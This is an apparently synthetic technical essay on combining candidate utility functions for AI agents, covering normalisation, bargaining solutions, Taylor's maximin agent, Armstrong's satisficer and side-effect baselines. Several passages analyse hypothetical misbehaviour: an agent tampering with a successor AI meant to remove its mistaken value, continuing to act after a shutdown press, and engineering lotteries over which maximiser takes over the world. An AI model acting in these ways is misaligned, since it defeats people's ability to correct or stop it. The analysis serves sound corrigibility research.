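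A fixed zero adds useful information even when levels and gains are both comparable. Roberts gives the example of a rule that treats utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. If the zero is arbitrary, we can shift and rescale both functions together without changing the ranking, so the rule must also treat (10, 10) as equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18). The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If zero marks some independent norm, we can only rescale the functions, and the rule no longer has to accept these equivalences. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), which applies this theory to traffic control, measures each party's savings against a reference cost. With a common unit, its conditions lead to a family of concave power functions of those savings, which depend on the reference cost because it sets their zero.

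d'Aspremont and Gevers require a rule to handle every conceivable list of utility functions, while a designer has one particular set. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that their characterisation of the sum still holds when the rule only has to handle functions that are already comparable. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) assumes that levels, units and zeros are all comparable across moral theories. This leaves nothing to normalise, but it is a strong assumption for a designer who has only a set of functions and no common measure.

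### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave a different argument for the sum, based on lotteries. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and the agent is indifferent between options that score the same on every candidate and prefers an option that scores higher on some candidates and lower on none. Then the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the candidates, with positive weights.

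To see why, we can treat each option as a point whose coordinates are its scores on the candidates. A lottery between two options lies on the straight line between their points, because each candidate's value for the lottery is the probability-weighted average of its values for the two options. The agent's utility for the lottery must be the same weighted average of its utilities for the two options. A function that averages in this way along every straight line has the form Σ w_i · v_i + b, and the constant b does not affect any choice.

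So an agent whose choices depend on the zeros and that respects unanimity must violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A maximin agent, for example, scores B at −6 and C at −4, their smallest gains, but scores the lottery with a 60% chance of B at 16.4. It therefore ranks the lottery above both of its prizes, which an agent that maximised expected utility could never do.

The violation is defensible as a deliberate hedge only if the agent can commit to the result of the toss. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so an agent that accepts it still has to decide how much a unit of one candidate utility function is worth in units of another.

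### Products of gains and bargaining

John Nash proposed the product of gains in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. Two parties can agree on any outcome in some set, and if they fail to agree they get the disagreement point d. Nash's solution is the outcome x, among those with no losses, that maximises

(u1(x) − u1(d)) · (u2(x) − u2(d)).

With candidate utility functions as the parties and the status quo as d, this is the product of gains. (Whether the status quo is the right disagreement point is a separate question.) Nash showed that his solution is the only one with four properties:

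- No other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Changing either party's zero or unit makes no difference.
- Removing outcomes other than the solution and the disagreement point makes no difference.

If the agent can toss a weighted coin between B and C, the Nash solution gives B a probability of about 50.5%, with expected gains of 13.2 on v1 and 21.7 on v2. The maximin agent gives B a probability of 60%, with expected gains of 16.4 on each.

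Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to Nash's fourth property in 1975. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without a loss to the other, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Suppose the agent has ten hours of machine time to divide, and each hour adds 1 to either v1 or v2. Both solutions give five hours to each. If v1 stops rising after five hours, the Nash solution stays at five each, because that division is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes to about 3.3 hours for v1 and 6.7 for v2, because the most v1 can gain is now half the most v2 can gain.

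They replaced the fourth property because the Nash solution can hurt a party whose opportunities improve. Suppose the best options have gains of (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100), and the agent can also use lotteries among them. The Nash solution is (75, 75). Now replace (75, 75) with (100, 70). For any gain on v1, the agent can now obtain at least as much on v2 as before, yet the Nash solution moves to (100, 70) and the gain on v2 drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rises from 75 to about 77 on each.

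Both solutions also fit Harsanyi's picture if we let the weights depend on the bargaining problem. At the Nash solution, the agent acts as if it had weighted each candidate by 1 divided by that candidate's gain. In the lottery example, these weights are 1/13.2 and 1/21.7, and they make the weighted sum the same for B and C. In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls such methods collective normalisations because the scaling of one function depends on the others. Any efficient outcome comes from a weighted sum in this way, apart from tie-breaking.

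Outside bargaining, using the status quo as the zero causes two problems for the product. It cannot sensibly rank options with losses, and it gives option D, which gains nothing on v1 and 5 on v2, the same score as doing nothing. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura defined a Nash social welfare function that avoids both problems by measuring gains from an outcome that is among the worst for everyone. Every option that everyone prefers to that outcome then has a positive product.

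But this changes the choice. If the worst outcome scores 80 on v1 and 0 on v2, the product is 312 for A and 960 for C, so C wins instead of A. The designer must also decide how bad the worst outcome is. If it is 10,000 points below Q on v1, then B's gain of 30 over Q raises the v1 factor by only 0.3%, and v1 has almost no influence. The lower the worst outcome is assumed to score on one candidate, the less that candidate influences ordinary decisions.

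### The zero leaves the scale open

Suppose two options have gains over the status quo of (4, 3) and (1, 20) under the utility functions v1 and v2. Multiplying v1 by ten leaves its preferences and its zero unchanged, but the effect on the combined ranking depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Original units | v1 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | First (3 against 1) | Second (10 against 3) |
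| Highest sum | Second (21 against 7) | First (43 against 30) |
| Highest product | Second (20 against 12) | Second (200 against 120) |

The minimum and the sum both switch options, in opposite directions. The product does not, because multiplying v1 by ten multiplies every product by ten. The proof for the weighted sum also applies to the product, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a change of units adds the same constant to every option. Products therefore need a zero but no common unit, while sums need a common unit but no common zero. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses this difference to measure how much a system loses when its users act selfishly. In its example, rescaling one user's utility changes the measure based on sums but not the one based on products.

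Allowing lotteries makes the minimum even more sensitive to the choice of units. The maximin agent gives B a 60% chance in the original units, but a 23% chance when v1 is multiplied by ten. The Nash solution gives B a 50.5% chance in both cases.

The product rule does not depend on the candidates' units. This is a drawback if the designer knows that the units are roughly comparable, because the rule makes no use of that knowledge. Under the product, doubling a gain from 0.01 to 0.02 on one candidate makes up for halving a gain from 50 to 25 on another.

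### Three ways to set the scale

An agent that uses sums or minimums needs a common unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare methods that derive this unit from statistics of each function, and Armstrong's post presents work he did with the three of them. Min-max normalisation equalises the distance from the worst option to the best across functions. Max-mean normalisation equalises the distance from the average to the best, and variance normalisation equalises the variance. Subtracting a constant from a function changes none of these quantities, so a designer can combine any of these methods with status-quo normalisation.

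For Q, A, B and C, counting each option equally, they give the following units.

| Method | Unit for v1 | Unit for v2 | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 34 | 56 | B and C tie |
| Max-mean | 22.5 | 38.25 | B |
| Variance (unit is the standard deviation) | 13.3 | 22.3 | B |

C had the highest sum in the original units. B and C tie under min-max because B is the best option on v1 and the worst on v2, and C is the reverse.

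Min-max scaling ignores everything between the extremes, which can give a theory far too much influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. Sophie can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Under min-max, the absolutist theory's single gap between permitted and forbidden acts is as wide as the whole utilitarian scale. The five lives at stake are about one four-billionth of that scale, so Sophie should tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only one in a hundred million.

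Armstrong answers the general worry about extremes by defining the maximum and minimum as the expected values of policies the agent can actually follow. Sophie has no policy that produces ten billion happy lives, so saving her family would be a much larger share of the range. However, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that if we go as far as rescaling within each decision, the agent can choose in circles, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. Such an agent also cannot treat any decision as more important for one theory than for another.

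Max-mean scaling can give a utility function more weight than its reverse. Suppose one function gives 99 options a score of 0 and one option −100, while another gives 99 options 0 and one option +100. The distance from the average to the best option is 1 for the first function and 99 for the second. Scaling sets both distances to 1, which puts the one bad option 100 units below the rest but the one good option only about 1 unit above the rest. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the method because they see no reason to favour the first function over its reverse.

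Armstrong nevertheless finds max-mean the most appealing, because the average is what a random policy would achieve and an agent's job is to get from there to the best. He sees less reason to count the worst case and worries that doing so invites extortion. These reasons explain why he measures from the average to the best, but not why the function with one terrible option should have 99 times the influence of its mirror image.

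MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to normalise by variance because they want theories with equal credence to have an equal say. A utility function that gives every option the same score has no influence on a choice, so they measure a theory's say by the distance between its utility function and the nearest such function. With ordinary geometric distance, equal say means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the same argument leads to min-max. They also measure a theory's say by how much a small increase in its credence improves the decision by that theory's own standard. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement equal for all theories.

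Armstrong's main objection is that irrelevant information can change the scale. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the agent's choice affects only v1 in the first and only v2 in the second. Their spreads are equal, so the two functions get equal weight. Now suppose that in the first situation the agent will also see whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue. A random policy then makes two independent choices in that situation, one for each colour, instead of a single choice, and these partly average out. The standard deviation of v1 across policies falls by about 29%, so its weight rises by 41%, although neither function depends on the star's colour. Min-max and max-mean do not have this problem.

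The method that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer avoids it too. They average the variance within each situation over all the situations the agent might face, weighted by the agent's prior probabilities. Splitting one situation into two with the same options leaves this average unchanged. But the agent then needs a probability distribution over every decision it could face and over the options in each. They accept that this is hard to use because they are giving a standard for correct decisions, but a designer has to build a procedure for making them.

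The simpler versions can also give different results depending on how many times an option is listed. In the four-option example, listing C twice changes the choice under max-mean from B to C, and listing B twice makes the same change under variance. Only min-max is unaffected by duplicates. We can remove the effect by assigning probabilities to options and having duplicates share one probability, but someone has to choose the probabilities.

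A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a more practical unit, in which one dollar is worth the same on every function. Cautious Utility similarly converts every gain into money. Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar depends only on a function's shape near the current situation, so two very similar functions could receive very different weights. The commenter answered that most real decisions concern small, local changes anyway. He also conceded that the method works badly under moral uncertainty, because a theory with diminishing returns gets less weight as the agent spends less on it, which leads the agent to spend even less.

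## An agent that maximises the smallest gain over the status quo

Jessica Taylor's 2015 proposal combines status-quo normalisation with the maximin rule. Her agent has a set V of candidate utility functions and a set of policies, where a policy is a complete plan for what to do after anything the agent might observe. It follows the policy π with the highest value of

m(π) = the lowest value of E[v(X) | O; π] over all v in V.

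X is the outcome, and O is a collection of observations built into the agent to distinguish our world from the others the agent might be in. The designer first shifts every candidate utility function v so that E[v(X) | O; shutdown] = 0. This makes m(π) the policy's smallest expected gain over shutting down at once.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Shutting down is one of the available policies, and it scores zero on every candidate, so m(shutdown) = 0. The agent picks the policy with the highest m, so the m of its choice is at least zero. m is the lowest of that policy's expected gains, so none of them is negative. The proof works whatever units the candidates are in, although the units still affect which policy the agent picks.

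The guarantee is useful only if the right utility function is in V, or is a weighted sum of functions in V with no negative weights. It also requires correct predictions, including of what happens after shutdown. If the agent values the status quo at 100 under some candidate when its true value is 120, a policy with a value of 103 looks like a gain of 3 but is really a loss of 17. Taylor points out that the status quo's value depends on things that are very hard to calculate, such as the probability that people go on to build a friendly AI. She also finds it unclear what happens when the agent can't work out all the logical consequences of what it knows.

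A less obvious condition is that O must contain what we know. Suppose there are two possible worlds, equally likely as far as the agent can tell. Its policy would gain 30 on v1 and lose 6 on v2 in the first world, and do the reverse in the second. The expected gain is 12 on each candidate, so the policy passes. But if we already know we are in the first world, then from our point of view the policy sacrifices v2. This resembles the weighted coin between options B and C, except that we have already seen how the coin landed.

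This worries Taylor because we can't write down everything in our memories for the agent to condition on, and because an agent that has all the information but draws poor inferences from it might be dangerous in the same way as one that lacks it.

### Learning which candidate is right

Taylor also wants the agent to learn which candidate is right. She therefore lets the probabilities depend on which one is right, and scores a policy π on v by E[v(X) | O; π, v], the policy's expected value on v if v is right. Her example has three possible outcomes.

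| Outcome | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 |

Without further information, the maximin agent picks the compromise x3, which scores 3 on both. Now suppose that before choosing it sees a signal that points to the right candidate 75% of the time. A policy of following the signal, with x1 if it points to v1 and x2 if it points to v2, scores

0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 0 = 3.75

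on either candidate, so the agent follows the signal. It would do so for any accuracy above 60%. Nobody had to supply a probability that v1 is right. The agent only needs to know how likely each signal is under each candidate, which Taylor compares to frequentist statistics, where one judges a procedure by how well it performs under each hypothesis without giving the hypotheses probabilities.

The learning conflicts with the guarantee. Suppose the signal is a supervisor's answer to a question, and O already includes everything in her memory. Her answer then follows from O, so the chance r that she points to v1 is the same whichever candidate is right. Following her answer scores 5r on v1 and 5(1 − r) on v2. One of those is at most 2.5, so the agent goes back to x3. In general, the agent learns nothing about the candidates from an observation that O already accounts for. The guarantee requires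 putting a great deal into O, which removes most of what the agent could have learned from. Taylor saw no clear way to fix this without relaxing the guarantee.

### Giving the agent a task

In a variant, the agent also pursues a particular function u, such as a task its operators have set. It maximises

ε · U(π) + m(π),

where U(π) is the expected value of u if u is right, and ε is a small positive number. The agent can now accept losses on the candidates, but there is a limit. Its chosen policy π* must do at least as well as shutdown on the whole formula, so

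ε · U(π*) + m(π*) ≥ ε · U(shutdown) + 0,

and therefore

m(π*) ≥ −ε · (U(π*) − U(shutdown)).

No candidate's expected loss can exceed ε times the amount that u gains over shutdown.

Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example gain 10, 100 and 20 on u. A's total is 10ε + 3 and B's is 100ε − 6, so the agent picks A when ε is below 0.1 and B when it is above. With ε at 0.2, the bound allows a loss of up to 20 on any candidate, and B loses 6 on v2. The bound is much weaker if u has no upper limit. An agent that can gain a billion on u may reduce some candidate by 1,000 even when ε is one in a million.

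Taylor hoped that this variant would help with corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose people press a shutdown button 10% of the time if u is right and 90% of the time if v is right, where v is the candidate with the lowest score. A plan that gains 1 on u and loses 1 on v, but only after a press, adds 0.1ε − 0.9 to the total, so it is worthwhile only if ε is above 9. Making the same trade only when nobody presses adds 0.9ε − 0.1, which is worthwhile if ε is above 1/9. The agent therefore becomes much more cautious after a press, provided it already treats a press as evidence against u and O doesn't screen that evidence off.

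But a cautious agent does not necessarily shut down. If it has already carried out B when someone presses the button, v2 is 6 below the status quo, and shutting down would leave it there. Since the agent maximises the lowest score, it may next start working to raise v2, which Taylor considers quite dangerous. The bound limits how far any candidate can fall in expectation, and a smaller ε tightens it. Taylor does not rely on the bound, because people who press the button may not trust the agent's calculations at all and would rather it just stopped.

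### Armstrong's satisficer

Taylor describes her rule as similar to a design Armstrong published three weeks earlier in *Creating a satisficer* (2015). A satisficer is usually an agent that stops once its utility reaches a set threshold. Armstrong uses the word more loosely, for an agent that pursues a goal without making huge changes to the world. A commenter on his companion post, *Defining a limited satisficer*, pointed out that an agent with a threshold would use everything it had to stop anyone who threatened to push it below that threshold. Armstrong replied that this is the kind of behaviour to avoid. He wants the agent's existence to make little difference to the expected value of v, for many possible functions v. He also wants the agent to be of little help to a maximiser of u and little threat to a minimiser of u.

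The design involves two other agents. The first, the designer, maximises u − v and can act only by designing the satisficer. It doesn't yet know u and v, so its design has to work for whatever they turn out to be. The second, the verifier, maximises εu + v and decides only whether to allow the design. The designer doesn't want to raise v, and the verifier will veto anything that lowers it by much, so v should stay roughly where it was. Armstrong assumes that u has an upper bound that is easy to approach, which also removes the problem with an unbounded u.

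The two proposals are similar but treat gains differently. Taylor's agent avoids losses but welcomes gains, so it takes option A, which raises both candidate utility functions. Armstrong's designer considers a rise in v undesirable. Armstrong's method aims for an agent that hardly affects other goals, while Taylor's aims for one that doesn't harm them.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Taylor asked whether it is safe to maximise u while holding the expected value of almost every v steady. She suspected that if no v under consideration comes close to human values, the agent could destroy human values without changing the expected value of any v. Armstrong replied that an agent would have to destroy or neutralise humans to destroy human values on any scale. He said this is hard to do without making life easier or harder for some future maximiser of v.

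Taylor's next example was an agent with no concepts for anything mental. It might lobotomise everyone without affecting any goal it can express. Armstrong answered that this would still register as a large effect, because the verifier expects to be released into the world later, and lobotomised people would resist it less. He wanted the design to detect the harm without having to define lobotomy.

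Taylor granted the point and raised a harder case. Suppose the agent sets up a lottery to decide which function's maximiser will take over the world, and adjusts the chances of εu + v and εu − v so that the expected value of v is what it would have been without the lottery. If a takeover by a maximiser of v is worth +100 and a takeover by a minimiser is worth −100, a fair coin gives v an expected value of zero. The agent can do this for almost every v it considers, and the likely result is a world run by something that has little to do with human values. She suggested that one might have to choose each function according to how likely its maximiser is to end up controlling the future, and trust that human values are probable enough to count.

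The same kind of lottery can pass Taylor's own test. For example, a 99% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of gaining 10,000 gives an expected gain of 1. This is a good bet if the candidate's numbers are right. But if whoever wrote the function down carelessly exaggerated the 10,000, the guarantee is almost certainly useless, although it still formally holds.

### When no action passes

If V contains both v and −v, only options that are neutral on both can pass the sign test, and at best they tie with shutdown. Taylor accepts this result because an agent that only shuts down at least reduces no utility in expectation. Designers who need the agent to act will see this as a failure.

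The agent can be paralysed even when no candidate is the exact opposite of another. Adding a third candidate v3 = −(v1 + v2) to the earlier example paralyses the agent, since any gain on both v1 and v2 is a loss on v3. An agent that has finitely many candidates and can use lotteries is unable to gain on all of them at once exactly when the status quo already maximises some weighted sum of the candidates, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. If such a sum can't rise, the candidates can't all rise together, which proves one direction. The other follows from a standard theorem about separating convex sets. A single candidate is therefore enough to paralyse the agent if the status quo already maximises that candidate.

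The rule does not use the designer's credences, so the agent cannot discount such a candidate even if she thinks it is almost certainly a mistake.

Paralysis becomes more likely as the set grows. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) expect an agent with dozens of competing objectives to choose "no action" most of the time if it can, because nearly everything else scores badly on at least one objective. In a second paper, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, they call this decision paralysis and suggest that the agent use it as a cue to ask a human for help. The agent should ask when its loss-averse rule rejects an option that a plain sum would have chosen and it has no other usable plan. For example, with only Q, B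 and C available and no coin to toss, the agent asks because the sum favours C but the maximin rule favours doing nothing. It doesn't need to ask if both rules favour doing nothing.

A smaller V reduces the risk of paralysis but is more likely to leave out something important. Values missing from V have no protection. If the agent can raise both v1 and v2 a little by using up something that matters only to a function outside V, it will do so however large the damage, because the damage doesn't lower any function in V. Ideally, V would contain everything people might care about and nothing else, but a designer who could write that list would have solved much of the original problem.

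### Where the effort goes

A commenter on Taylor's post called the general difficulty the "Ensemble Stability problem": some candidates may be wrong, and the agent should not sacrifice the others to them. The commenter worried that a candidate with much lower scores than the rest would take all of the agent's attention. Taylor replied that normalisation mostly prevents this, because every candidate starts from zero. She conceded that one candidate might still be much harder to raise than the others and would then absorb more of the resources.

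An agent that maximises the smallest gain can spend nearly all its effort on the utility function that is hardest to increase. Suppose it has 100 hours, and each hour raises v1 by 1 or v2 by 0.01. The smallest gain is highest when the two gains are equal, so the agent spends about 99 hours on v2 and one on v1, gaining 0.99 on each. An even split would have gained 50 on v1 and 0.5 on v2. Without normalisation, if v2 also started 10 points below v1, the agent would spend all 100 hours on v2 and v2 would still be lower. Setting the zero at the status quo removes the difference in starting points but not the difference in rates, which is partly an artefact of units. Maximising the product of gains would give 50 hours to each, because changing the units doesn't change which split is best.

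If v2 can't rise, the maximin agent has no reason to spend time on v1, because its smallest gain stays at zero regardless. It is therefore indifferent between shutting down and option D, which gains 0 on one candidate and 5 on the other. Breaking ties by the next lowest score, as leximin does, would fix this particular case.

### A later AI without the mistake

The same commenter asked what happens if one candidate is a mistake and the agent predicts that people will notice and build a new AI without it. The agent would then seem to have a motive to prevent the new AI, or to tamper with it so that it includes the mistaken value. Taylor answered that the status quo already includes people designing that AI, so blocking it would be a loss on whatever function it was going to serve. The agent therefore won't block it unless that function is missing from V.

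This answer is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't remove the motive. In the case below, one candidate is right and one is mistaken, and all gains are relative to a future in which people build the new AI undisturbed.

| Plan | Gain on the right candidate | Gain on the mistaken one | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the new AI | −100 | 20 | −100 |
| Tamper with the new AI | −10 | 15 | −10 |
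| Do useful work and leave the new AI alone | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Do useful work and tamper | 20 | 15 | 15 |

The agent rejects the first two plans, as Taylor said. But it prefers the last plan to the third, because useful work alone produces no gain under the mistaken candidate. Under the right candidate, the gains from the useful work outweigh the loss from the tampering, so the result is still better than the status quo and the guarantee holds. But people are left with a new AI that contains the error they had tried to remove.

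### Softening the minimum

One response to these cases is to replace the minimum with a less strict rule. The commenter suggested a rule that starts close to a sum and approaches maximin as the agent's resources grow. A reply under Taylor's post suggested a soft minimum. Armstrong had already mentioned one for his satisficer in *Defining a limited satisficer*, because averaging over many possible functions could let a few extreme ones dominate.

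The posts don't give a formula. A standard one, for gains g on the various candidates, is

−(1/k) · ln(average of e^(−k·g)).

When k is close to zero, this is nearly the average gain, and as k increases, it approaches the smallest gain. The commenter's proposal would amount to letting k rise with the agent's resources. The three interventions in the earlier example score as follows.

| k | A | B | C |
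|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (the average) | 3.5 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3.4 | −5.3 | −3.3 |
| Very large (the minimum) | 3 | −6 | −4 |

The choice switches from C to A when k is about 0.09. Doing nothing scores zero for every k, so the agent never picks an option with a score below zero. With n candidates, this means that no expected loss on any one of them can exceed ln(n)/k. (If the average of n positive numbers is at most 1, none of them can be more than n.) For ten candidates and k = 0.1, the limit is about 23. The agent can no longer guarantee zero losses, but a pair of opposite candidates doesn't stop it from acting, because a large enough gain on a third can outweigh a small movement on those two. The designer has to choose k in the candidates' own units, so the scale problem returns in full.

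### Experiments with loss-averse agents

Smith and colleagues tested related rules on learning agents in 2021 and 2022. Their agents transform the value of each objective with a curve that passes through zero and falls steeply below it, then add up the results. They wanted zero to stand for taking no action, and they required the transformation to preserve the sign of each objective. Their most successful curve turns a value x into

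ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

A value of 3 becomes about 1.4, while −3 becomes about −19. They call it SFELLA, for split-function exp-log loss aversion.

The test environments were four small grid puzzles from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and others. In the two bottle puzzles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it is holding two. Dropped bottles break in the first version, but the agent can pick them up again in the second. In the third puzzle, Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way without getting it stuck in a corner. In the fourth, it can take a shortcut through doors, and should close them behind it. Each puzzle has a performance objective and an alignment objective, which penalises side effects such as broken bottles. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and Smith and colleagues repeated every condition 100 times.

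The experiments compare SFELLA with a plain sum and with the best earlier agent, which first satisfies a threshold on the alignment objective and then maximises performance. The comparison uses a combined score in which one unit of alignment is worth 10 to 50 units of performance. The scores are averages during training, with rewards at their original scale.

| Puzzle | SFELLA | Threshold agent | Plain sum |
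|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

SFELLA's clearest success was with the breakable bottles, where it learned both objectives together while the threshold agent was slow to learn the performance objective. It failed badly at Sokoban, and with the unbreakable bottles the plain sum did slightly better than either of the other agents. After training, the best of the new agents differed very little from the threshold agent. Its advantage was that it made fewer mistakes during training, which would matter for an agent that learns while acting in the real world.

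Smith and colleagues also multiplied the rewards for one objective at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100. Multiplying the alignment rewards by ten raised SFELLA's Sokoban score from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the threshold agent's. Multiplying them by 100 in the breakable-bottles puzzle lowered SFELLA's score from 6.54 to −3.49. They had designed the curves for values between about −3 and 3, but the puzzles produce a much wider range. The gains in our four-option example also extend beyond the intended range. SFELLA picks A on the original numbers, because B's loss of 6 becomes a loss of about 402. If we divide every gain by ten, it picks C.

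In a second experiment, they applied the curve to each reward as it arrived, rather than to the agent's estimate of an action's long-run value. SFELLA then lost its lead on the breakable bottles task and did much worse than the threshold agent on the doors task. In a third experiment, they rounded the values before transforming them, to test whether smoothness explained the original success. On the breakable bottles task, rounding one objective to the nearest 100 instead of the nearest 0.01 lowered SFELLA's score from about 6.5 to −40, which supports that explanation.

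These results are weak evidence about status-quo normalisation itself. The agents had only two objectives, so they never faced the paralysis that Smith and colleagues expect with dozens. Zero was also not quite the status quo, because the breakable-bottles puzzle gives a small penalty for every step until the agent finishes, and an agent that stood still would score below zero. The experiments do show that a smooth curve that weights losses more than gains can help an agent learn, and that its effect depends heavily on units.

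### Treating disagreement as information

More recent work considers what an agent could do, other than refuse to act, when its candidate utility functions disagree. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, examines choices where neither option is better but the two aren't equally good. One sign of such a choice is that slightly improving one option doesn't settle it. Wang argues that agents built as optimisers can't recognise these cases. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always finds a winner or a tie. An agent that discards an option only when another is better on some objective and worse on none can't tell a hard choice from an easy one. It would keep both preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake as options if each served a different objective.

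He suggests giving the agent several reward models, each a weighted sum of the same objectives with slightly different weights, and having it form a preference only when they all agree. Suppose one model weights v1 and v2 equally and another gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. C scores higher than B under the first model and lower under the second. Adding a point to C's gain on v1 changes neither ranking, so the agent can mark the choice between B and C as hard. This comparison doesn't require a common zero, so the agent needs a baseline only if it needs a fallback when the models disagree.

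Using weighted sums as the candidates also makes the sign test much less strict. Under those two sets of weights, B gains 12 and 26.4 over the status quo and C gains 23 and 1.4, so both now count as improvements. A maximin agent would pick B. An option with an enormous gain on one objective and a trivial loss on another no longer fails automatically, because no reasonable weighting would let the loss outweigh the gain. But the guarantee now covers only the weighted sums, not the individual objectives, so B passes despite losing 6 on v2.

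Wang presents the idea as a conceptual sketch and doesn't test it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model, and he points out that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice back to its driver. He also thinks recognising a hard choice is easier than resolving one. People can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer an option, but an agent would have to change its own objectives to do the same, and it isn't clear that people should let it.

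## What "the status quo" refers to, and whether it is a fair baseline

Taylor sets each candidate utility function to zero for the future in which the agent shuts down. Other authors compare an agent's results with the world as it is today, or with a world in which the agent never acted. For an agent that hasn't acted yet, in a world that stands still, all of these give the same zero. They differ once the world is changing by itself or the agent has already changed it. "The status quo" can then mean four things:

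- The present state, meaning the world as it stands when the agent makes its plan. The agent subtracts v(s), the value of that state s if nothing in it changes.
- The future if the agent shuts down now. The agent subtracts E[v | h, shutdown], where h is everything that has happened before it makes its plan. It calculates this once per plan.
- The future if the agent had never acted. The agent subtracts E[v | no action ever], which leaves out the effects of everything it has done.
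- The future if the agent does nothing from this step on. The agent subtracts E[v | h_t, nothing from step t on], where h_t is everything that has happened before step t. It recalculates this at every step.

The names for these below are the present-state, shutdown, never-acted and stepwise baselines. Taylor's proposal uses the shutdown baseline.

### The same cases under each baseline

Suppose one candidate gives 10 points to an intact vase and 100 points to a new AI that people are about to build. The table shows how that candidate scores four things the agent might do.

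| What the agent does | Present state | Shutdown | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a vase break that was already about to fall | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the wind break a vase through a door it opened before making its plan | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Lets the wind break a vase through a door it opened earlier in its plan | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Stops people from building the new AI | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

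The first row describes a harm already under way. It counts as a loss under the present-state baseline, so doing nothing scores −10. Taylor's guarantee then fails, because its proof requires shutdown to score zero on every candidate. If nothing can save the vase, no option passes the sign test.

The two rows about the door describe a delayed effect of the agent's own act. Under the never-acted baseline, the agent remains responsible for the vase whenever it opened the door, but under the shutdown baseline it is responsible only if opening the door was part of its current plan. An agent that makes a new plan every morning is therefore not responsible for the delayed effects of what it did on earlier days, and one that replans at every step is effectively using the stepwise baseline.

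The time at which the zero is set affects what happens when people ask the agent to stop. Taylor worried that an agent that had already lowered v2 would start trying to raise it again once someone pressed the shutdown button. It would do so because her zero stays where it was when the agent made its plan. If the zero moved to the moment of the press, shutting down would score zero on every candidate, so the agent would have no loss to repair. But for the same reason, it would have no motive to close a door it had left open.

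Taylor's answer about blocking a later AI depends on her defining the status quo as a future, as the last row shows. If the baseline were the present state, which doesn't include the new AI, an agent that blocked the project would lose nothing by this candidate's standard. A maximin agent would then have a reason to block the new AI if any other candidate scored it as a loss.

The stepwise baseline gives the right answer here only if the agent hasn't interfered yet. If the agent has already talked people out of the project, the default future no longer contains the new AI, so keeping things that way scores zero.

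Switching off and standing idle can also lead to different futures. If an agent shuts itself down, its builders may restart it or replace it with something similar, so the shutdown baseline would include the replacement's work and any damage it does. If the builders wait for an idle agent to do something, the stepwise baseline includes none of these effects. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid some of this by conditioning on the AI never being switched on, but then the zero is set at a world in which nobody has seen the AI run.

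### Tests of side-effect baselines

Researchers compared several of these baselines between 2018 and 2020, in work on side effects, which are unwanted changes that an agent makes while doing a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for the task. Its general form is

Σ w_x · f(V_x(baseline state) − V_x(current state)).

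V_x measures how well the agent could achieve some goal x from a given state, and w_x is a weight. The difference in brackets is the agent's loss on x relative to the baseline. Each goal therefore works like a candidate utility function with its zero at the baseline, except that it measures what the agent could still achieve rather than what it has achieved. The function f determines what is penalised. The relative reachability measure uses a separate goal of reaching each possible state, and penalises only losses. The attainable utility measure uses arbitrary reward functions as goals, and penalises gains as well.

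In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid puzzles, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. With a present-state baseline, both measures made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Under the never-acted and stepwise baselines, the person eats the sushi by default, so the agent left it alone.

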